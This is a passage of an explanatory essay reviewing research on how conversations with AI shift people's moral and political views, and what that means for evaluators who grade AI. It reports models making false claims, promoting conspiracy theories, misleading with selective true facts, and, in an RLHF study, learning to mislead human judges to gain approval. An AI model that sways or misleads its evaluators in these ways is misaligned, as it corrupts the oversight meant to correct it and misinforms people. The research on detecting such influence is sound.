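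Dai's more ambitious hope is to find out what people are doing when they make progress in philosophy, a subject called metaphilosophy. If researchers understood the process well enough to teach it to an AI, they could judge the AI's reasoning by something other than whether it convinced them. A critic thought this unlikely because thousands of years of ethics had produced little consensus. Dai thought that few people had worked on this problem and that it might be tractable, but expected others to build dangerous systems before anyone solved it. In June 2026, people still disagreed about whether they had to solve it before they could trust AIs on crucial questions. Dai discussed the question that month in Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*.

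Carlsmith thinks that people can put off much of this work, because they get philosophical questions wrong all the time without disaster and only need to take the next few steps well. Meanwhile, researchers can collect good examples of philosophical reasoning and study how AIs reflect under controlled conditions. But Carlsmith worries that the problem of manipulation can't wait, because the advanced AIs that help with this research will already be able to manipulate the researchers.

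## How far AI conversations move moral and political views

Carlsmith's worry about manipulation is urgent only if talking to an AI can change people's opinions substantially. If an assistant barely affects evaluators, a developer can use their later verdicts to grade it without much risk. Researchers usually measure the effect by asking people for their views before and after they talk to a language model. Views often shift a lot immediately after the conversation, but the shift is much smaller months later. People disagree about how much of this happens outside paid studies.

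### Moral dilemmas

In 2023 Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl published an early experiment on moral advice from ChatGPT. The chatbot was inconsistent about whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Participants tended to agree with whichever advice they read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much the advice influenced them. They only read the advice, though, and couldn't argue with the chatbot.

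In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) let people argue with two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One reasoned as a deontologist, who thinks morality consists in following rules, such as the rule against killing. The other reasoned as a utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.

To measure how far people lean each way, they used a method called process dissociation. In a typical moral dilemma, someone can prevent a great harm by doing a smaller one. A person who approves may care a lot about the outcome, or may just not mind doing harm, and one answer can't show which. Process dissociation therefore uses two kinds of dilemma. In ten of them, the harmful act does more good than harm, so the two theories conflict. In another ten, a similar act achieves too little to justify it, so both theories reject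 it. If *I* is the share of conflicting dilemmas in which a person rejects the act, and *C* is the share of the others in which she rejects it, her utilitarian score *U* and deontological score *D* are

*U* = *C* − *I*

*D* = *I* / (1 − *U*)

*U* measures how much a person's answers depend on the outcome. *D* measures how often they reject the harmful act when the outcome isn't deciding their answer. Suppose two people each reject the act in four of the ten conflicting dilemmas. The first rejects it in eight of the other ten, which gives *U* = 0.4 and *D* = 0.67. The second rejects it in only five, which gives *U* = 0.1 and *D* = 0.44. The first person cares more about both outcomes and avoiding harm, although both rejected the act equally often in the conflicting dilemmas.

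In the first study, 124 people answered all 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models before answering again, averaging about two and a half exchanges per dilemma. Two weeks after that, they answered alone once more. Each model raised people's scores for its own theory and left their scores for the other roughly unchanged.

| Difference between the two groups, in standard deviations | Right after the conversations | Two weeks later |
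|---|---|---|
| Deontological score | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian score | 0.98 | 0.73 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.90 means the average person who talked to the deontological model scored higher than about 82% of those who talked to the utilitarian one. The figure is about 70% for a difference of 0.53.

Lyu and colleagues take the lasting difference as a sign that people had absorbed the arguments and weren't just going along with the model. That may be right, but the final session used the same 20 dilemmas that people had discussed, so some people may have remembered their conclusions about each case without changing their general outlook. The study also had no group that answered without an AI, so it compares the two models only with each other.

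A second study, of 274 Americans, included a group who answered alone. Compared with that group, people who talked to the deontological model scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontology and 0.75 lower on utilitarianism. The utilitarian model raised utilitarian scores by 0.67. Participants then rated 11 proposed policies that they hadn't discussed with the model, including one to legalise euthanasia for competent adults who request it.

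Lyu and colleagues estimated how much the conversations had changed people's policy views by shifting their moral leanings. On a seven-point scale, the rise in deontological scores lowered agreement with euthanasia by an estimated 0.22 points and with abortion rights by 0.52. It also lowered people's willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies, from gun restrictions to the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues suggest that deontological thinking makes people wary of endorsing changes that might break a moral rule. The utilitarian model had no detectable effect of this kind, perhaps because people who care about outcomes can still disagree about what the outcomes will be.

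These policy results are weaker evidence than the changes in moral scores. They estimate only one route by which the conversation could affect opinions, and other routes could cancel it out. The researchers randomly assigned people to models but couldn't randomly assign their moral leanings, so something else may explain why people with higher deontological scores disliked the policies. If the effect is real, an assistant that discussed one moral question with an evaluator could change her judgment on another. A developer who compared her views before and after the conversation would miss this if the comparison covered only the question she had discussed.

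### Candidates and policies

The best-known political experiment is "Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues", published in *Nature* in 2025. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,000 Americans rated their preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, then talked for about six minutes to a chatbot randomly assigned to support one of the candidates. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?*, Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her, while Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved just over two points towards him.

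A shift of four points out of 100 is substantial late in a presidential campaign, when few people change their minds about the candidates. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* puts the effect at roughly four times that of the average political advertisement tested in 2016 and 2020. The researchers found larger effects when they repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

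People seem to move further on policies that they feel less strongly about. In a study that Simon describes, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed several hundred political issues with 19 language models, and their views moved by about 10 points out of 100 on average compared with a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a single message written by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

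Political campaigns already employ people to change minds, so it matters whether AI is better at it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy proposals from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a person who tried to increase their agreement, and then rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a person. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and a control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

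The researchers gave the human persuaders many advantages. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After they lost to the AI, 43 of them came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person's views, and look up what the AI would have said at any point.

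| Persuader | Average change in agreement, compared with the control group | How much further the unrestricted AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
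| AI limited to human speed and message length | About the same as the coached debaters | 4.2 points |

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and started almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The coached debaters matched the AI's persuasiveness only when the researchers held it to a similar length and speed. Hackenburg and colleagues link the AI's usual lead to the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation. The lead held across all ten proposals, and no individual human persuader did reliably better than the AI.

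The average changes also don't show how often people switched sides. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of people. A developer who records only which answer an evaluator chooses would see each of these switches as a complete reversal.

In the fourth experiment, the AI and professional fundraisers tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. This makes it less likely that participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, although giving away part of such a small bonus costs people little.

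### How long the changes last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants about their views again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 people from the first three experiments who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The AI and the fundraisers no longer had a detectable effect on donations.

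The AI kept only about a seventh of its effect, but that was at least as large a share as people kept of theirs. Hackenburg and colleagues see a reason why the AI's effect could have faded faster than people's. Its long, quick messages may have left participants less opportunity to think of objections, and views formed with little scrutiny tend not to last. One conversation didn't convert most people for good. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect or add to it, but these experiments didn't test that.

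The changes in moral scores in the study by Lyu and colleagues faded less, but the follow-up came after only two weeks. In the group that talked to the utilitarian model, utilitarian scores kept about four-fifths of their rise, and in the other group deontological scores kept about seven-tenths. These results don't establish that moral views change more permanently than political ones, because the follow-ups came at such different times and the measures were different.

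### Whether politics is a special case

People may resist political arguments more than other arguments because their political views are part of who they are. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) compared a political topic with a non-political one in *The persuasive power of large language models*. They had 403 Americans debate GPT-4o for three rounds about either whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security or whether social media makes people stupid. The model always argued against the participant's initial position.

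After the debate, participants reported views about 10 points closer to the AI's position on a 100-point scale, and the change was much the same for surveillance, the political topic, as for social media. During the debate, however, their messages shifted more slowly on surveillance. Another language model rated how far each message agreed with the statement under discussion, and by this measure participants moved towards the AI's position by about 7 points per round on surveillance and 11.5 on social media.

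The study used only one topic of each kind, so the slower movement could be due to something about surveillance in particular. It also had no control group, and people who give a strong opinion the first time sometimes give a milder one the second time without any persuasion. The study therefore can't show how much of the 10-point change came from the conversation.

Liu and colleagues also told half of the participants that the chatbot was American and the other half that it was Chinese. People who thought it was Chinese trusted its intentions less before the conversation, but their views shifted just as much.

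### From paid studies to everyday life

In all these studies, participants had agreed to discuss the topic for several minutes. Simon thinks that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them once they are listening. The cost of reaching people also narrows AI's advantage over other campaigning. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI would cost between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

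Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that the results don't carry over to real politics at all. One campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections sent voters texts from AI chatbots, and only 1.7% replied. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied kept talking to the chatbot for an hour or more, which is about 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters contacted. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models covered five campaigns, none of which had gained much of an audience.

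Tadepalli also points out that Republican groups paid for most of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet Democrats did about four points better than the polls predicted in key races. This is much weaker evidence, because polls miss for many reasons and an AI-generated advertisement is very different from a 14-minute conversation with a chatbot. The texting figures are more relevant, and they suggest that the chatbot's main problem was that hardly anyone answered.

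Few experiments have tested AI persuasion in people's ordinary lives, partly because this is hard to do ethically. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the tactics used in one attempt, in which undisclosed AI accounts debated people on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The researchers who ran the experiment decided not to publish their results after a backlash over its ethics.

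The strongest field evidence comes from Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. The experiment divided 3,160 people at random into three groups, who used a chatbot for eight weeks:

- The first group's chatbot secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
- The second group had an ordinary chatbot.
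- The third group also had an ordinary chatbot, but then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds about the policy.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, that equals about 1 person in 100 changing sides after the hidden persuasion and about 21 in 100 after the open conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument.

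The same result also supports the earlier experiments, because Kalla, like other researchers, found a large effect when people did sit through an argument. Unlike in the open conversation, the chatbot in the hidden persuasion concealed its aim, had to wait for the subject to come up, and competed with everything else people wanted to talk about. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered most. If people rarely raised the policy, the small effect reflects how seldom the chatbot could argue more than how well it argued.

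Hackenburg and colleagues accept that attention limits AI's influence. They note that the amount of content people see varies far more than how persuasive each piece is, and that 14 minutes of sustained conversation is hard to arrange outside a paid study. But they give reasons to take their results seriously. Effects that last for months are hard to explain by inattention or politeness. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and campaigns have begun to use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Someone who asks a chatbot about a policy has already given it the attention that the texting campaign couldn't get.

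Studies with paid participants give a reasonable estimate of how much an AI can change the views of someone who is listening, but a poor estimate of how much it changes public opinion. The effect on public opinion matters more for a national election, but the effect on listeners is more relevant to people evaluating an AI, because they have already agreed to listen.

### The evaluator's position

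None of these experiments tested people whose job was to grade an AI, so any comparison with evaluators is an inference. Kalla's reassuring conclusion depends on people being free to avoid the persuasive conversation. An evaluator doesn't have that freedom if the developer requires her to read the assistant's argument before giving a verdict. In this respect she is much more like the people in the open conversation than like those who used the secretly persuasive chatbot. The developer has put the question of the man with dementia in front of her, so it doesn't have to come up by chance.

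In another respect, the evaluator may be closer to the group that faced hidden persuasion. People have reason to be on guard when an AI openly argues for a policy, but a slanted briefing looks like ordinary help. She could therefore give her full attention to an assistant whose slant is hidden, a combination that neither of Kalla's persuasion groups faced. The assistant might have less influence than the persuasive chatbots if nobody has told it to argue for a side, but Lyu and colleagues' models changed people's views on policies the models never mentioned.

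A modest effect may be enough to change a grade. Suppose 100 evaluators rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they favour honouring the man's request, and choose answer A if their rating is above 50. At first 50 choose it, and another 20 have ratings between 41 and 50. A briefing that raises every rating by 10 points, about the average in the large UK study, would increase the number choosing A from 50 to 70.

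The developer can train evaluators to notice one-sided arguments and warn them that the assistant may be trying to persuade them, which a campaign would never do for voters. The evidence on whether such warnings work is mixed. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Warning them beforehand that it would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken its effect, and their belief still fell by about 9 points. However, the estimate of the warning's effect was imprecise and is compatible with a reduction in the AI's persuasiveness of up to 6 points.

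Two studies had more encouraging results. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), showing participants a card before the conversation that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive intent and exact instructions reduced its influence on their views of UK policies. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation also gave some protection. The results may differ because strong evidence against a conspiracy theory remains strong even if the person presenting it has an agenda, while an argument about policy depends more on trusting the speaker to select facts fairly. If so, warnings might help with questions like euthanasia, but a developer would still need to find out whether they make evaluators discount good arguments as well as bad ones.

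Limiting the assistant to short, slow messages would help less than the debating results might suggest. These limits removed the AI's advantage over coached experts, but it still moved people by nearly 10 points, so an evaluator would still be reading messages about as persuasive as a champion debater's.

The effects fade over several months, so they can still influence a grade that the evaluator gives five minutes after the briefing. A developer could ask her to grade again much later, when most of the assistant's influence has probably worn off. But by then she may also have forgotten the sound reasons it gave her, so a return to her earlier view wouldn't show that the assistant had misled her.

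## Whether views move because people learn something

An average shift of 10 points would be less worrying if people changed their views because they had learned something. A developer could then treat an evaluator's later verdict as better informed. But learning is hard to observe in a short conversation, so researchers have instead counted an AI's factual claims and checked whether they are true, compared the changes in opinion with those that follow public deliberation, and looked for manipulative tactics.

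### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the UK study that found the 10-point shift, also tested what makes some models more persuasive than others. Its three experiments had 76,977 participants in all and covered 707 political issues. The researchers varied the model's size, training and instructions, and the information it had about the user.

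| Change to the model | Extra persuasion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in its initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Picking its most persuasive replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Picking its most persuasive replies (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Training it on examples of persuasive conversations | 0.3, not distinguishable from zero |
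| Telling it to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving it information about the user | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive on average, but among the commercial models size had no reliable effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o changed people's views more than GPT-4.5 or Grok 3, which were probably much larger. Personalization had little effect, even when the model knew the user's age, politics and reasons for holding their view.

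The researchers trained a reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how far each reply would move someone's views. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. A developer who grades an assistant by evaluators' later views could also select for persuasive replies without meaning to.

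Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy the researchers tried. Simply telling it to be persuasive worked better than two techniques that human campaigners use: reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", which relies on sympathetic personal conversation.

The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions tested, and 75% among the commercial models. This fits the finding that an AI limited to human speed and message length loses its advantage over coached debaters.

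The models seem to have persuaded people mainly by giving them facts, and those who accept influence that informs may find this reassuring. But density measures only what the model offered. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and conversations in the study lasted nine minutes on average. Someone reading claims at that rate may weigh a few and take the rest as a sign that the case is strong.

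### More claims, less accuracy

Many of the claims were also inaccurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with professionals' ratings, rated 81% of the claims across the study as accurate. Accuracy usually fell when persuasion rose. For example, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% otherwise. Picking the most persuasive replies made the open models slightly less accurate. Training them on examples of persuasive conversations made them more accurate but no more persuasive.

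A lower percentage doesn't necessarily mean that people heard fewer true things. The researchers estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training:

| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in views | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |
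| Accurate claims per conversation | About 5 | About 16 |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | About 1 | About 7 |

People in the second column would hear three times as many true claims and seven times as many false ones. Whether they end up better informed depends on which claims they remember and which change their minds, and neither the count nor the percentage measures that.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but wasn't detectably more persuasive. Across all conditions, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Models may run out of accurate facts when they try to produce a lot of them. The false claims would then be a by-product, but people still gave little sign of noticing them.

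### Doubts about the role of facts

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, later gave newer models the same instruction to use facts, but found no overall advantage in persuasion. In discussions of the minimum wage and of college tuition for illegal immigrants, the instruction made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 somewhat more persuasive. But it nearly halved GPT-5's persuasive effect, from about 20 percentage points to 11.

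Chen and colleagues also had an AI rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Conversations that relied more on named sources and numbers didn't change people's views any more than others did. Calls to action, such as urging someone to ring their state representative, had the strongest association with persuasion. These are correlations, and a model may suggest a phone call only once the person already seems convinced. Named sources and numbers are also a narrower category than checkable claims, so the two studies don't contradict each other outright. Still, the newer results make it harder to assume that a persuasive model must be informative.

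Researchers can also ask people whether they learned anything. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, support for the petition rose more where people reported learning more (a correlation of 0.87), but reported learning had no such link with signing. In a second experiment, giving information about the issue changed attitudes more than any other strategy but raised signing the least, though still by 16 percentage points.

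Grading is partly expressing an opinion and partly taking an action, so it isn't clear which pattern evaluators would follow. If grades follow the same pattern as signatures, an assistant could change them without evaluators feeling they had learned much.

People's trust in the speaker also affects whether they are persuaded. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued for the consensus view among economists, under instructions not to fabricate evidence. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. They may still have considered the evidence, since it is reasonable to discount facts from someone who may have selected them. But the finding means an assistant could gain influence by appearing neutral, without improving what it tells people.

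### Persuading people of conspiracy theories

Feeling informed is weak evidence of being informed, because false claims can produce the same feeling. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued either for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, the researchers allowed the AI to invent evidence. About nine in ten of the theories in the first three experiments were false, so these experiments come close to having known correct answers, which moral questions lack.

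| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
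| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

Both unrestricted versions of GPT-4o were about as good at leading people towards a falsehood as away from one. The later models varied, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Very large changes in belief were more common when the model argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more on a 100-point belief scale, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

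In the first two experiments, people rated the AI higher when it misled them. In the first, they gave the misleading AI 6.2 out of 10 for telling them things they hadn't heard before, compared with 5.1 for the AI that argued against the theory. They also thought the misleading AI's arguments were stronger and found it less adversarial, but they considered the two equally unbiased. Costello and colleagues suggest that surprising claims may feel more informative. The participants also half-believed the theories already, so an AI that argued for a theory was taking their side. If evaluators react the same way, their ratings of how much an assistant taught them would favour an assistant that misled them.

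Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its power to promote the theories by almost two-thirds but left its power to debunk them largely intact. In about 15% of conversations, it failed to argue for the theory at all. Often it began by setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and people's belief fell by 14 points on average. Even without the accuracy instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

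When the restricted GPT-4o did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the standard model's effect. It could still choose suggestive facts, leave out their context and place them side by side to imply something false. Researchers call misleading people with true statements paltering, and checking each sentence for accuracy can miss it.

A rule against false claims would probably help less on a moral question than it did here, where it weakened the case for the conspiracy theories partly because the facts were against them. In the dementia case, an assistant could use plenty of facts to persuade the evaluator either to honour the man's request or to set it aside. The rule would stop the assistant from inventing a neglected patient, but it wouldn't make it mention the facts on the other side.

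People's new beliefs were easy to reverse. After the AI had argued for a theory, a second AI rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. The researchers could correct these beliefs because they knew which claims were false and told people they had probably been misled. To correct an evaluator who had received a slanted but accurate briefing, someone would need to notice what the briefing had left out.

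The last experiment also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Arguments against the theory made people much less willing to share posts supporting it, but arguments for it had little effect on sharing, even with the models that had raised belief. People may be more careful about what they say publicly than about what they believe. An evaluator's private opinion and the verdict she would defend could therefore change by different amounts.

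### Comparing conversations with deliberative polls

Another approach is to compare an AI's influence with that of a process people already trust. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Between the opening and closing surveys, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing materials, discusses them in small groups and questions experts who disagree. The poll is meant to show what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly, so its result is a rough, collective version of idealized judgment.

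People can accept this standard without agreeing beforehand on which way opinion should move, as long as they agree that the process is fair. Earlier research has also found that participants in these polls know more afterwards, so there is some reason to think their views change because they learn.

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Some concerned taxes, benefits, energy or voting, and others concerned how chatbots should behave. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each person one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed one group of proposals, and the rest talked about travel. The participants asked the models to act as discussion partners, and nobody told the models to persuade. That role is closer to an evaluator's assistant than to the persuaders in most other experiments.

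Support for the proposals tended to move in the same direction after the AI conversations as it had in the polls. The association was statistically significant for both the political proposals and the ones about chatbots. It was absent among people who had talked about travel, so it came from discussing the subject. The six models had similar influence, even though people liked some considerably more than others.

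The conversations differed from the polls in their effect on polarization. On a scale from 0 to 10, the polls narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the AI conversations left it almost unchanged. A made-up example shows how this can happen even when average opinion moves by the same amount. Suppose there are equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans:

| Support for a proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Gap |
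|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 7.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| After a deliberative poll | 7.35 | 3.65 | 5.50 | 3.70 |
| After talking to an AI | 7.50 | 3.50 | 5.50 | 4.00 |

The average is the same after both, but the poll has brought the two sides closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear more often than fellow citizens with opposing views would have. They didn't test this explanation. Opinions overall also became slightly more spread out after the AI conversations, but the increase wasn't significantly larger than in the group that discussed travel.

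### Why the same direction isn't enough

Suppose a deliberative poll on the dementia case moved people towards honouring the request because they learned how carefully the man had worded it. An assistant could move opinion in the same direction with a frightening story about decline. The benchmark would count the two changes as a match because it compares only how opinions shifted, not why. It also compares group averages, so it can't show whether any particular evaluator changed their mind for a good reason.

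Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that AI models may influence people in very different ways from deliberation, and they warn against training models to match the polls. An assistant might sometimes inform people better than the organisers did and shift their views in the opposite direction, and training would then penalise the improvement. Training would also create the kind of incentive the benchmark is supposed to detect, because it would reward a model for pushing opinion towards the poll results whether or not people learned anything.

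The polls have their own limits as a standard. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and no selection is entirely neutral. Results also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration and several other issues. To use the method for euthanasia, a developer would need a recent poll on the subject, and evaluators from outside the United States might not accept an American one. Even with a suitable poll, the method would be better for spotting suspicious influence than for approving verdicts. If an assistant consistently moved people in the opposite direction from well-run deliberation, the developer would have good reason to find out why.

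### Looking for manipulative tactics

The most direct approach is to read the conversations and look for manipulation. In their Google DeepMind experiments, Akbulut and colleagues had an AI check the conversations about public policy for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, disparaging other groups, false promises and pressure to conform. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies when the researchers told the model to use such tactics, and in 8.8% when they told it not to deceive anyone.

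On public policy, the model changed people's views about equally often in both conditions, although it used the tactics more than three times as often in one of them. But the instruction led more people to strengthen their existing preference about an investment, and more people to switch from one health supplement to another. People in India responded differently from those in the US and the UK in nearly every comparison, so a developer with evaluators in many countries can't rely on results from just one.

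The results for individual tactics were also mixed. People were less likely to change their views in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged others. None of the tactics was significantly associated with what people did afterwards, such as donating money. Appeals to fear and guilt may backfire, or the model may have used them when someone was already resisting. The researchers didn't randomly assign individual tactics, so their data can't separate the two explanations.

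A low count of manipulative tactics therefore shows only that the model avoided the kinds of pressure on the list, not that people changed their minds for good reasons. The list doesn't include leaving out inconvenient facts, which is the tactic an evaluator's assistant could most easily use without anyone noticing.

### Applying the measures to one briefing

Suppose one assistant gives the evaluator all ten true facts about the man with dementia, while another gives her only the five that favour honouring the request. Suppose also that both briefings move her towards honouring it, and that a deliberative poll on the case moved opinion slightly in the same direction.

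| Measure | All ten facts | Only the five on one side |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable claims | 10 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Replies with manipulative tactics | None | None |
| Same direction as the poll | Yes | Yes |

The two differ only in the number of claims, and the second assistant could close that gap by finding five more true points for the same side. A developer could detect the slant by comparing how far each briefing moved people with how far the poll moved them, but only if someone had already held a poll on this question.

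The experiments on conspiracy theories suggest another test. After the one-sided briefing, someone could give the evaluator the five missing facts and see whether she changes her mind again. If the briefing raised her confidence in honouring the request from 45% to 70%, and the missing facts lowered it to 50%, most of the first change depended on what the assistant left out. But if she had read the two sets of facts in the opposite order, she might have ended at 60%, and the developer would still have to decide which figure to use as the grade.

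## Whether training on approval teaches models to sway their judges

In most of the persuasion experiments, someone told the model to persuade. A developer who trains an assistant for evaluators wouldn't do that, so the results show what a model can do on request but not whether ordinary training would lead it to do the same. Three claims are at stake:

- Training on approval rewards a model for swaying the people who approve.
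- Models trained in the standard way learn to do it.
- What they learn extends to moral and political questions.

Few people dispute that training on approval rewards an assistant for swaying its evaluator, because the assistant's words affect her opinion and her opinion determines its grade. There is more disagreement about what standard training teaches models to do, and the best-known experiment on this question has serious problems.

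### Three minutes to check an answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025) compared how well people judged a model's answers before and after the model's RLHF training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Participants earned more money for correct judgments.

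For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers that people accepted before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in percentage points |
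|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's summary are percentage-point rises in the share of wrong answers that people accepted. In relative terms, people accepted between 50% and 62% more of the wrong answers. They approved the models' answers more often overall, but the models' accuracy barely improved.

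The trained reading model invented statistics and picked out misleading passages. The original model had done this too, but less convincingly, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed. Models rewarded for correctness itself improved and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flaws in the reward caused the problem.

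### Stories that the model could not read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on this experiment but found problems in its code, which they described in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025). During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough to answer the questions, and in roughly 87% of cases the stories didn't. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, with none of the story, so it couldn't check answers for correctness and could only reward arguments that sounded right.

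A model in this position can do little but guess and then defend the guess. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, their models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then fixed the version that used Chatbot Arena. They gave both the model and the reward model the whole story, so the model could earn more reward by answering correctly. This meant replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had ended at about 50% in the original experiment.

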